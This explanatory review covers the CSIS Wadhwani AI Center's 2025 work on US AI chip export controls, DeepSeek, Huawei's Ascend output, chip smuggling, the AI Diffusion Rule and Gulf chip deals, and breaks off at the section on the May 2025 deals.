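# The CSIS Wadhwani AI Center's Publications of 2025

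## The center and the chip controls it wrote about

The Wadhwani AI Center is the artificial intelligence program of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan, nonprofit think tank in Washington. Its staff study how AI affects national security, geopolitics, economic competition and regulation, and they write mainly for officials in the United States and allied countries. Much of their work in 2025 examined how well US export controls had kept the best AI chips out of China, and what Washington should do next. Export controls are legal limits on selling a technology to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses, and the US government has used them for this purpose since 2022. AI chips, also called GPUs, are the processors that do the calculations behind AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's.

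### Staff, output and money

CSIS launched the center on April 3, 2023, with $5 million from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur on the CSIS board of trustees (CSIS, 2023). The founding director, Gregory C. Allen, had joined CSIS in 2022 from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he was director of strategy and policy. He wrote much of the center's 2025 work on chips. Allen was still director when he testified to a House subcommittee on April 8, 2025, but was a senior adviser by the time he testified to a Senate subcommittee on December 2. CSIS named Aalok Mehta director on November 4 (CSIS, 2025). Mehta had worked on AI policy at Google, and before that at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT. The center is now part of CSIS's Economic Security and Technology Department.

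Allen has since left CSIS. He announced his departure on April 16, 2026, in a short podcast episode with Mehta, *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, and Mehta took over as host on May 28.

CSIS as an institution takes no policy positions, but its authors can take their own. Allen opened *DeepSeek*, his written testimony of April 2025, by stating this rule and telling the subcommittee that the views were his own. In the same testimony, he faulted Congress for neglecting the agency that enforces export controls and asked for more money and staff for it.

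The center also published widely on subjects other than chips. CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page for 2025 lists work by Laura Caroli on the European Union's AI Continent Action Plan and on state legislation after the veto of a Virginia AI bill, Hiroki Habuka on Japan's approach to AI governance, Caroli and Matt Mande on a United Nations dialogue about AI, and Kateryna Bondar on drones in Ukraine. Mehta closed the year with a commentary against federal efforts to target state AI laws. The podcast was the most regular product, with 43 episodes in 2025 according to the directory Play Podcasts. Some episodes came out very soon after the events they covered. In *AI Diffusion Framework*, Allen and Schwartz (2025) analyzed a new chip rule on January 13, the day the Biden administration released it.

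CSIS lists its donors by gift range, without exact amounts. According to *Our Donors*, the lists cover gifts of $5,000 or more in the fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025. Several donors had a direct stake in chip policy. The companies below come from CSIS's *Corporations* list and the governments from its *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* list.

| Size of gift | Chip, AI and cloud companies, and Gulf companies | Governments with a stake in chip policy |
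|---|---|---|
| $250,000 and up | Amazon, Qualcomm, Aramco (the Saudi state oil company) | United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | ASML, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Samsung, SK Americas | United Arab Emirates, Qatar |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Infineon, Semiconductor Industry Association | |
| $5,000 to $49,999 | Apple | Netherlands |

OpenAI, Anthropic and TSMC are not on the corporate list. The Wadhwani Foundation appears in the top band of CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* list.

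These donors have different interests. Export controls reduce sales in China for Nvidia and the Dutch toolmaker ASML, while Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle buy the same scarce chips that Chinese firms want. The Emirates spent 2025 seeking American chips for themselves. So even if donors influenced CSIS papers, the list would give little basis for predicting which way a paper would lean. CSIS denies that donors influence its work. Its *Ethics & Accountability* statement describes its scholars as independent, says CSIS does not lobby or represent outside interests, and cites strict conflict-of-interest policies. It also promises to disclose sponsorship of particular projects on the publications themselves. Allen's main chip study, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 7, 2025), discloses that it had no direct sponsor and was funded by general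 support to CSIS, which many donors provide.

### How companies make an AI chip

Making an AI chip involves design, manufacturing and packaging, which different companies often do. A designer such as Nvidia, or Huawei in China, lays out the circuits. A contract manufacturer, called a foundry, prints many copies of the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into separate chips called dies. TSMC is the world's leading foundry, and SMIC is the leading one in mainland China. Finally, a packaging plant joins one or more dies to memory and seals them into a finished unit.

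AI dies are big, so a wafer holds few of them. The die of Huawei's Ascend 910B measures 665.61 square millimeters. A standard wafer, 300 millimeters across, has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, enough for 106 dies if none of it went to waste. But rectangular dies can't fill a round wafer completely, and CSIS puts the actual number at roughly 80.

Many of those 80 will not work properly. Yield, the share that do, falls steeply as dies get larger, because manufacturing defects land at random and a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, with *D* defects per unit of area, a die of area *A* has no defects with probability *e*^(−*DA*). When Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7-nanometer process in 2020, about 41.5 percent of its dies were free of defects. At the same defect rate, a die one-tenth the size would have a yield of about 92 percent in this model (the tenth root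 of 0.415). Apple's A12 phone processor, which is about that small, had a yield above 90 percent at TSMC in roughly the same period. A foundry can therefore be good at making phone chips and still struggle with AI chips.

Designers reduce the problem by building in spare parts. Nvidia's chips also contain tiny electrical fuses. By blowing the right ones after manufacture, the company can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest as a slower chip, a practice that turned out to matter a great deal for US policy.

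The memory in the package is also a bottleneck. An AI processor needs a constant flow of data, which ordinary memory can't deliver quickly enough. It therefore uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. Samsung of South Korea is one supplier. Packaging also ruins some units, so not every good processor die becomes a finished chip.

Foundries print circuits with light, in a step called lithography, and finer circuits allow more computing from the same silicon. Engineers label each generation of the process in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes and no one has ever exported to China. Older deep ultraviolet machines can reach 7 nanometers, and SMIC has made chips at that level since July 2021, but going further without EUV is hard.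 ASML's chief executive has estimated that the EUV ban will leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West, though China was already working on its own machines.

AI companies need enormous numbers of chips like these for two reasons. The first is training, the process of making a model, in which thousands of chips work on a single calculation and constantly pass results to one another. The speed of the links between chips (the interconnect) therefore matters nearly as much as the speed of each chip. In March 2025 the largest AI cluster, the Colossus data center of Elon Musk's xAI, had about 200,000 chips. Allen's December 2025 Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, put the price of a leading chip at $25,000 to $60,000, so the chips in a cluster this size would cost at least $5 billion.

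The second is inference, which means running a finished model for users. Serving one user takes little computing, but OpenAI was serving 400 million a week in early 2025, and models that "think" longer before answering use more computing per question. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in February 2024 that inference made up 40 percent of the use of its chips, compared with about 10 percent around 2016. The bank Barclays expected inference to reach 70 percent of demand for AI computing by 2026. Export controls can therefore hold back even a country with a good model, because without enough chips it cannot serve the model widely.

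### The controls up to January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. In early 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to cover all controlled technologies and destinations worldwide.

The first Trump administration made the first moves against China's advanced chipmaking. One was to block sales of EUV machines to China. SMIC had ordered one in April 2018, and industry sources told CSIS that in early 2020 ASML was about to ship EUV tools to China.

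The other concerned Huawei, which was already on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign firms that others may not supply without a license. In 2020 the administration extended the restrictions to foreign foundries that use American equipment, including TSMC, Huawei's manufacturer. By then Huawei had launched a 7-nanometer AI chip, the first Ascend 910, in mid-2019, before Nvidia had one on sale. Beijing had also ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to drop foreign technology within three years, which would have given Huawei a large captive market. Without TSMC, Huawei could not fill the orders, and Nvidia gained. Allen calls the cutoff temporary because Huawei later got dies from TSMC through shell companies.

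On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration expanded its controls from one company to the whole country, restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Some of the equipment rules covered all of China, while others depended on the buyer and the purpose. Under the second kind, a US firm could sell a machine to a factory making older chips but not to one making advanced chips. The Netherlands added controls on some deep ultraviolet machines in 2023.

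One of the most useful parts of Allen's March study explains how the chip rule came to have a loophole. BIS had set two thresholds, one for total processing power and one for interconnect speed, and the ban applied only to chips above both. Officials knew this would stop Nvidia's best product, the A100, and its coming successor, the H100. They expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. They also saw that Nvidia might design a chip that exceeded one threshold and stayed under the other, but assumed this would take the usual several years.

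The officials who wrote the controls had not anticipated that Nvidia could bring finished chips under the interconnect speed limit by blowing fuses. Nvidia did this to A100s, left their processing power unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100, also took some minor re-engineering. Both chips were legal, and they were slower only when many had to work together. Clever software can reduce that slowdown, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek later showed with its H800s.

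Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022. It closed the gap in October 2023, with new thresholds that covered the A800, the H800 and comparable chips from other companies. In the year between the two rules, Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China. The two chips made up only part of that total, which includes products that few people use for AI. The account of what officials believed and when is harder to check, because Allen's sources are anonymous. The claim about the fuses also relies on unnamed industry sources, though the claim that the two chips were sold legally does not.

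The study cites two accounts of how much the weaker interconnect hurt Chinese buyers, and they seem to conflict. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the A800 and H800 were so close to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power for the same results, which Allen takes to be the effect of using H800s in place of H100s. Both could be true if buyers still preferred a legal chip at double the effective price to a smuggled one. But a performance loss that large would mean that the 2022 rule was more effective than its reputation suggests.

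Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with another chip for China, the weaker H20. BIS turned to the parts China needed to make AI chips at home, and in December 2024 it restricted sales of advanced HBM to the whole country. A foundry in Shanghai may produce a good processor die, but the die is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. Bloomberg had reported the plan in August, so Chinese companies had about four months to stock up legally. Allen compares this to an internal debate over a surprise attack that ends in a compromise to attack without the surprise. He calls it an "egregious failure with strategic consequences." The criticism seems fair, since a limit on a part that buyers can store loses much of its early effect if they know when it is coming.

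The last measure in the sequence, the Foundry Rule, came on January 15, 2025, days before President Biden left office. Two days earlier, the AI Diffusion Rule had sorted all countries into three tiers of access to AI chips. The Foundry Rule addressed the use of shell companies, which was how Huawei had got its dies. Under the older rules, a foundry could take an order from an unfamiliar design company unless it had reason to think that the chip or the customer was off limits, and a shell company could hide those reasons. The new rule moved advanced chip production to a white list. A designer that isn't on the list now has to overcome a presumption against it, so inventing a new company name no longer helps.

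Allen expected the rule to make it very hard for Chinese AI firms to use TSMC again, even through elaborate chains of shell companies. The one way around it he saw was for a company already on the white list to order chips for Huawei and pass them on, which Huawei would offer a lot of money for. He proposed convincing TSMC that the penalty for supplying Huawei would far exceed the profit, and warned that Huawei might try the same approach with Samsung or Intel.

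## DeepSeek, Huawei and whether the controls worked

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. A week later its app was the most popular free download on Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed. Allen responded in his March study for CSIS, which made 21 "key judgments," roughly half on DeepSeek and half on Huawei. He repeated the main ones to a House subcommittee on April 8. He thought the controls had slowed China even though Washington had designed them badly and enforced them weakly, but that they could never do more than delay it.

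### DeepSeek's costs and chips

Much of the shock came from one number, $5.576 million, which many people took to be the cost of building a model close to the best American ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation. DeepSeek used 2,664,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) to pretrain V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It used another 119,000 to extend the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training, the later tuning that makes a model useful to people. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2,788,000 by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Its cluster of 2,048 H800s finished the pretraining in under two months.

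So $5.576 million is roughly what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. It doesn't cover earlier experiments, the chips used to serve users, or the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Allen told the subcommittee that the figure also left out post-training. In fact it includes the 5,000 hours of post-training, but they account for only $10,000, so the small error doesn't undermine his point. He also noted that DeepSeek had been open about what the figure covered.

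The research firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. It put their spending on servers at $1.63 billion, almost 300 times the widely quoted cost of V3's final training run. Both figures could be right, because 50,000 chips provide 438 million GPU-hours a year and the final run would have used less than 1 percent of that.

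Any H100s DeepSeek had would be contraband, because Nvidia has never been able to sell that chip legally in China. DeepSeek said it used H800s, though it would have had good reason to hide its use of any other chips. Allen found the H800 claim credible for V3, since many of the model's design choices suit chips that, like the H800, have slow links between them. He left open whether the company also had H100s, which some Chinese media said it had used for R1.

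Allen did not think the low cost should have surprised anyone. He cites an estimate by the nonprofit Epoch AI that better algorithms were tripling what a given amount of computing could achieve each year. DeepSeek's January 2025 models roughly matched the best American models of mid-2024, so it made sense that they cost less. He was surprised, though, that the lab was Chinese and that its technical team had been educated almost entirely in China.

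The evidence for "on trend" is mixed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. This makes the reported hours believable, but the formulas don't measure how good the model is. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an equal or weaker model that took 30.84 million hours on better chips. At a threefold gain per year, that elevenfold saving should take more than two years, but Llama was only five months older. However, Llama is easy to beat on efficiency because it uses all of its parameters on every token. V3 activates only a small part of its parameters at a time, a design that other labs already knew. DeepSeek was probably ahead of the published trend, but its lead over American labs is harder to judge because they had found some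 of the same techniques and not published them.

### Did scarcity help China?

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, made the best-known case that the controls had backfired (Zhang, 2025). She argued that restrictions meant to hamper China had spurred innovations that would let its firms challenge American tech giants. A company that can't buy more chips has to get more out of the ones it has. A Brookings commentary also suggested that the controls might be accelerating Chinese AI.

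Allen granted that DeepSeek's engineers had worked on efficiencies suited to the H800 because that was the most attractive research open to them. But he thought the argument failed for three reasons.

One argument was that every leading lab was already pursuing efficiency for financial reasons. High-Flyer had been obsessed with it before the controls existed, because fast computing is an advantage in trading. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls created the motive, but a weaker one to the claim that they changed the direction of the work. DeepSeek's engineers worked below CUDA, Nvidia's standard programming software, and wrote low-level instructions that few AI researchers use. Allen himself treats V3's fit with the H800's slow links as evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, so he can hardly deny that the restriction shaped the research.

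Allen also asked how far along China would be without the controls. Before 2022, Chinese firms were spending nearly as much as American ones on data centers and publishing nearly as many highly cited papers, and he thought it entirely possible that they would have taken the lead. That can't be tested directly, and the closest evidence comes from companies that were short of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." His remark doesn't refute Zhang outright, since a firm can learn from a shortage that hurts it, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls helped DeepSeek overall.

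DeepSeek also had outages and stopped accepting new users after R1 became popular. The company blamed cyberattacks, while Allen thought it had run out of computing capacity. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that Chinese AI companies routinely acknowledge that they still lack computing power.

Allen also replied that Nvidia, with an estimated 90 percent of the market, could sell every chip TSMC made, so any chip that went to China would have come at the expense of a customer elsewhere, usually in the United States. That is a sound argument for the controls as long as chips are scarce, and in 2026 Nvidia was still planning around a shortage of memory. But it doesn't really answer Zhang, because Chinese firms could have become more skilled even as American firms got more chips.

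On balance, Zhang seems right that the controls pushed Chinese engineers toward certain methods, and Allen seems right that those methods were a poor substitute for the missing chips. DeepSeek published nearly all of its techniques, so American labs could apply them with far more hardware. Cheaper AI also did not reduce demand for chips, although investors had feared in January that it would. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend nearly 50 percent more on AI chips and data centers in 2025 than in 2024.

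### Copying, smuggling and enforcement

Some of DeepSeek's progress may have come from American models. In distillation, a developer feeds questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, against the company's terms of service. Allen called the evidence quite strong, pointing out that DeepSeek's early models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. That detail alone is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a model could also pick up the phrase from the large amount of ChatGPT output on the web.

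Allen worried more about incentives. A drug company spends about $2.4 billion on a typical new medicine and relies on a patent to earn it back. If AI models are similarly expensive to invent and cheap to copy, but have no protection that China will respect, the firms that pay for the research may not recover the cost. Allen had little faith in lawsuits, because Chinese courts had sided with local companies when American chip firms accused them of theft. He concluded that the lasting advantage would come from owning the data centers that run the models, which made the chip controls more important.

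Smugglers were undermining those controls. Industry sources told Allen that large-scale smuggling of H100s was underway by early 2024, and The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Singapore was the billing address for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue but the shipping destination for 2 percent. Companies often have ordinary reasons to pay from one country and take delivery in another, so the difference doesn't measure smuggling, though Singapore did arrest three people.

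Allen thought BIS needed more money and staff to stop the smuggling, along with better data analysis and help from the intelligence agencies. The administration has since come to agree with much of this. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to Congress, Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs the bureau, said enforcement resources were "spread too thin." He asked to increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. He also said penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and cited an indictment over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. A scheme of that size suggests Allen was not exaggerating the problem, although an agency head asking for money has reason to stress both his successes and his workload.

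### How many chips Huawei could make

Allen considered Huawei a greater threat than DeepSeek, because China would no longer need Nvidia's AI chips if it made enough good ones of its own. Huawei's best chip in early 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two 910B dies. DeepSeek reportedly found that the 910C had about 60 percent of an H100's performance at inference and was unattractive for training.

Huawei had two suppliers of dies. Government officials told CSIS that it had obtained more than 2 million from TSMC through shell companies, a practice the Foundry Rule later aimed to stop. The other supplier was SMIC, which was making about 20,000 7-nanometer wafers a month. SMIC had enough lithography machines to make more but lacked American equipment for etching, deposition and inspection. According to Allen's sources, it solved this in early 2025 by taking over unused machines from two other Chinese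 chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and from a Huawei plant. SiEn and Pensun had told American suppliers that they would make only older kinds of chips. SMIC then aimed for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of the year.

| Step | Dies from TSMC (one-time stock) | SMIC at 50,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 2 million | 4 million a month, at 80 per wafer |
| Fully working dies | 2 million (assumed) | 800,000 a month, at 20 percent yield |
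| 910Cs before packaging losses | 1 million | 400,000 a month |
| 910Cs if 75 percent survive packaging | 750,000 | 300,000 a month |

Allen's calculation ended at 400,000 a month, which he noted packaging would reduce. Applying his 75 percent figure for packaging gives 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year. He did not expect SMIC to make that many, because Huawei also needed 7-nanometer chips for its phones, laptops and telecom equipment, and SMIC had other customers. He also wasn't sure Huawei had enough HBM.

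Anyone can check the figure of 80 dies per wafer from the size of the die. Almost all the other figures in the table come from sources Allen does not name. The Financial Times, also citing anonymous sources, reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield had reached about 40 percent, which would double SMIC's figure in the table to 600,000 finished chips a month. Allen's industry sources said this was wrong, and he suggested the newspaper's sources had counted dies that work at reduced performance.

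Later evidence supports the TSMC figure. SemiAnalysis put the total at 2.9 million dies, and a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a laboratory analysis that found TSMC dies inside the 910C, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The yield is still uncertain, but Huawei's later move to smaller dies suggests a yield problem. Epoch AI reports that its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters in place of two of about 665. In the simple defect model, a process that yields 20 percent at the larger size would yield about 38 percent at the smaller one.

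Allen argued that SMIC's use of American equipment for 7-nanometer chips was already illegal. On May 13, 2025, BIS applied similar reasoning to the chips' users. It said in guidance that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been designed or made in violation of US rules, and that using them without authorization could be a violation too. BIS first announced that using Ascends "anywhere in the world" broke US export controls, then softened this to a warning about risk. The guidance could deter a data center in Malaysia or the Gulf that also wanted Nvidia chips. It had less force inside China, where Huawei sold most of its output.

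### CUDA and CANN

Buyers of an AI chip also need software that lets programmers use it. Nvidia and its customers have invested billions of dollars in Nvidia's software, CUDA, which solves many hard problems that programmers would otherwise have to solve again. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, was far behind. In 2024, even Huawei employees complained to the Financial Times that it was unstable, and industry sources told Allen that DeepSeek thought CANN would need years to become a real alternative. When Google moved its AI work off Nvidia's chips, the move took two to three years to bring benefits. Meanwhile, many of Huawei's Ascend chips in China were underused because too few models could run on them.

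Allen feared that DeepSeek would fix this. Its engineers had shown they could work beneath CUDA, and its popularity might draw other programmers to CANN. But when DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascends, according to Epoch AI it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was training on smuggled Nvidia chips. Allen had expected DeepSeek to use Ascends for inference but not for training. That was about right, though most of its inference still ran on Western hardware in September 2025.

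### What Huawei made in 2025 and 2026

Official and private estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Kessler told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs, in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and said the official number was far off. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, though it took some of its data from SemiAnalysis. The higher figure looks more likely because Huawei had so many TSMC dies in stock. But even that is less than three months of production at Allen's hypothetical rate of 300,000 a month.

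Memory was the main obstacle. SMIC's advanced capacity was on course for at least 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, close to the target Allen had reported. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could have had enough dies for far more chips, but it did not have enough HBM to go with them. Chinese firms had stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung had shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 controls and the compliance deadline. Those shipments strongly support Allen's complaint about advance warning. The shortage also shows that the HBM control worked once the stockpile began to run down.

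SemiAnalysis then overestimated the effect. It predicted that without more foreign HBM Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026, and dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable. But Huawei used slower memory, and Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million units for 2026. Half of them are the Ascend 950PR, a version for the part of inference that depends least on memory speed. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, and even that may be high, since Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. The shortage has also made Huawei's chips expensive. In September, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the HBM-equipped 950DT cost over $37,000, up 20 to 50 percent in two months.

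Allen had predicted that China would have "millions" of Ascends within a year or two. Adding SemiAnalysis's 507,000 for 2024 to the later estimates gives about 2.8 million by the end of 2026, so he was right about the count. But Epoch AI puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. An Institute for Progress estimate that Feith cites is lower, at 1 to 2 percent of US production. Neither estimate accounts for Huawei's weaker software, which would widen the gap in practice.

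### The size of the American lead

Finally, Allen wrote that it was unrealistic to expect a US lead of more than "a year or two," even with extremely aggressive controls. The lead in released models has been well below that upper limit.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so their lag behind the best American models is a fair guide to how far China is behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how much earlier a public proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind on its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open-weight model had replaced it.

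Other measures show a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. That difference suggests that public scores overstate how well the open models perform. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks. All of these measures compare only released models, and American labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

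The gap in models is therefore much smaller than the gap in chips. Even if Huawei doesn't catch up, Chinese labs can train on Nvidia chips they bought legally or smuggled, learn from published research and distill American models. But serving a model to hundreds of millions of people takes many chips, and the controls have hurt China more there than test scores show.

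## The AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf chip deals

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips can still try to smuggle them out of another country, or rent time on them in a foreign data center. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to prevent both by limiting how many AI chips most of the world could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. That same week, it announced chip deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia that were larger than the rule would have allowed.

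### Tiers, quotas and location limits

In February 2025, Barath Harithas explained the rule in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. He worked in the think tank's Economics Program, not the Wadhwani AI Center.

The top tier had 18 countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and their companies could buy as many chips as they liked for use within the tier. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could expect to be refused chips. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen. Poland and the Baltic states were also in the middle tier, although they are NATO members.

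Each middle-tier country could import a total of 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027, so a country that used up its allowance in 2025 would have to wait until 2028 for more. Orders of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents needed only a notification and did not count toward the total. A company from a middle-tier country could also apply for a higher limit of its own, which rose from about 100,000 at the end of 2025 to 270,000 a year later and 320,000 at the end of 2027. To qualify, the company had to cut its supply chain ties with China, meet strict security standards and win the approval of four US departments.

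American companies had an easier route. With one approval they could build data centers across the middle tier, provided they kept at least 50 percent of their AI computing in the United States, at least 75 percent in the United States and the top tier combined, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have placed 70,000 in India, more than India's national allowance.

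BIS set these limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, so a more powerful chip uses more of the allowance. A B200, from Nvidia's next generation, counts as about 2.27 H100s, and a GB300 as about 3.79, so 50,000 H100s equal roughly 21,990 B200s or 13,190 GB300s. Harithas then assumed that chip performance would keep doubling every 1.9 years, in which case the same allowance would cover about 6,400 of the chips he expected in 2027.

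Harithas called this the "shrinking reality" of the quota, which is a little misleading because the 13,190 GB300s would provide as much processing power as the 50,000 H100s. The country's share of the world's computing would have shrunk, however, because American companies could fill ever larger data centers with the new chips. He thought the rule was meant to have this effect and keep the middle tier at least a generation behind.

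### The case for the rule and against it

Harithas fairly explains the reasoning behind the rule. BIS could not inspect every data center in the world, so it would leave fewer spare chips for smugglers to divert and steer the remaining chips toward companies that accepted monitoring. Middle-tier countries would also end up renting computing power from American cloud companies, and leaving would be expensive once they had moved their data and software.

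Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave two further reasons for caution about the Gulf deals in a May 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. Both also support the rule. She wanted the world's largest data centers to be in the United States because AI abilities with major security implications would probably emerge in them first. She also thought inspections and location tracking could control chip smuggling fairly well, but that a Chinese group renting chips through a shell company would be harder to catch. She did not want to cut the rest of the world off from American technology.

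Harithas did not object to the aim, but he expected the rule to cause resentment. He thought forbidding a country to try to lead in AI was very different from telling it that it would probably never succeed. He worried that a group of middle-tier countries would take a "Third Way" and build modest AI systems of their own, perhaps with specialized chips or designs based on RISC-V, an open standard. They would not need to match Nvidia to become less dependent on Washington. He was less worried about them switching to Huawei, which he did not expect because the company could not supply them.

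Harithas also feared that the rule would help Chinese open models. The rule restricted exports of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights were public. Harithas conceded that few middle-tier developers could use this exemption, because they would have to rent computing power and could not prove in advance that they would publish the weights. But they could avoid the problem by building on the models that DeepSeek and other Chinese labs were giving away.

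Malaysia had the most to lose from the rule. SemiAnalysis expected the country's data center capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was due to lease 628 megawatts of that capacity, which shows why Washington wanted the rule. Harithas suggested a new tier for countries like Malaysia, with higher quotas in return for better enforcement.

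He also predicted that Trump would probably keep the rule and expand it, because it gave Washington a strong bargaining tool.

### The center's study of the UAE

The rule would have been an improvement for the UAE in some ways. American companies already needed a license to ship any advanced chips there, and the rule offered a defined route to large quantities. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published in January 2025, examined whether the country should have that many chips. Its authors were Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Wadhwani center, Lennart Heim of RAND and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment.

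They had visited in October 2024 with other American scholars, interviewed senior officials and executives, and toured a 21-megawatt data center. The UAE embassy in Washington helped arrange some of the meetings, and the Emirati government paid for travel and accommodation for some of the group, though not for RAND's staff. The study discloses this and adds that the government had no input into the text. Many of the people they met wanted Washington to approve more chips, so the study's evidence against the Emirati position carries extra weight.

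Much of the paper concerns G42, the UAE's leading AI company, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and American officials wanted to know whether the company had really cut ties with China. G42 said it had sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology firms in 2023. A representative told CSIS that G42 was also scrapping $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, though another admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

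However, Bloomberg had reported that G42's Chinese holdings went to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. This is the most damaging item in the study, because it suggests that G42 divested in name only. The state telecom company e& still worked with Huawei, and it owned 40 percent of Khazna, the developer building Microsoft's data centers in the UAE. The study also describes Beijing's silence about the discarded equipment as odd and raises the possibility of a quiet understanding. That is weaker evidence, since China could have had other reasons not to complain.

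The data center's security seemed to match normal American commercial standards. The paper said this was probably not enough, because companies design such measures mainly to stop criminals, not a foreign state. It also questioned Microsoft's claim that American chips would lock the UAE into American technology, because G42 already bought from several chip companies and was writing software that would let its customers ignore which chip they were using.

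The study's cost estimate is less careful. It says Khazna might build for about a quarter of the usual price, based on a reported $272 million for a 100-megawatt center, or about $2.7 million per megawatt. But Khazna's chief executive put the average cost of its new centers at $8 million to $12 million per megawatt, close to the American average of $10 million to $11 million.

G42 executives told the authors they could eventually build about 5 gigawatts of data centers in the UAE, around 30 times what they were building for Microsoft. The study advised Washington to "proceed with caution," supporting the Microsoft projects while being wary of the larger plan and asking what the government was doing about Emirati companies other than G42.

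### The deals of May 2025

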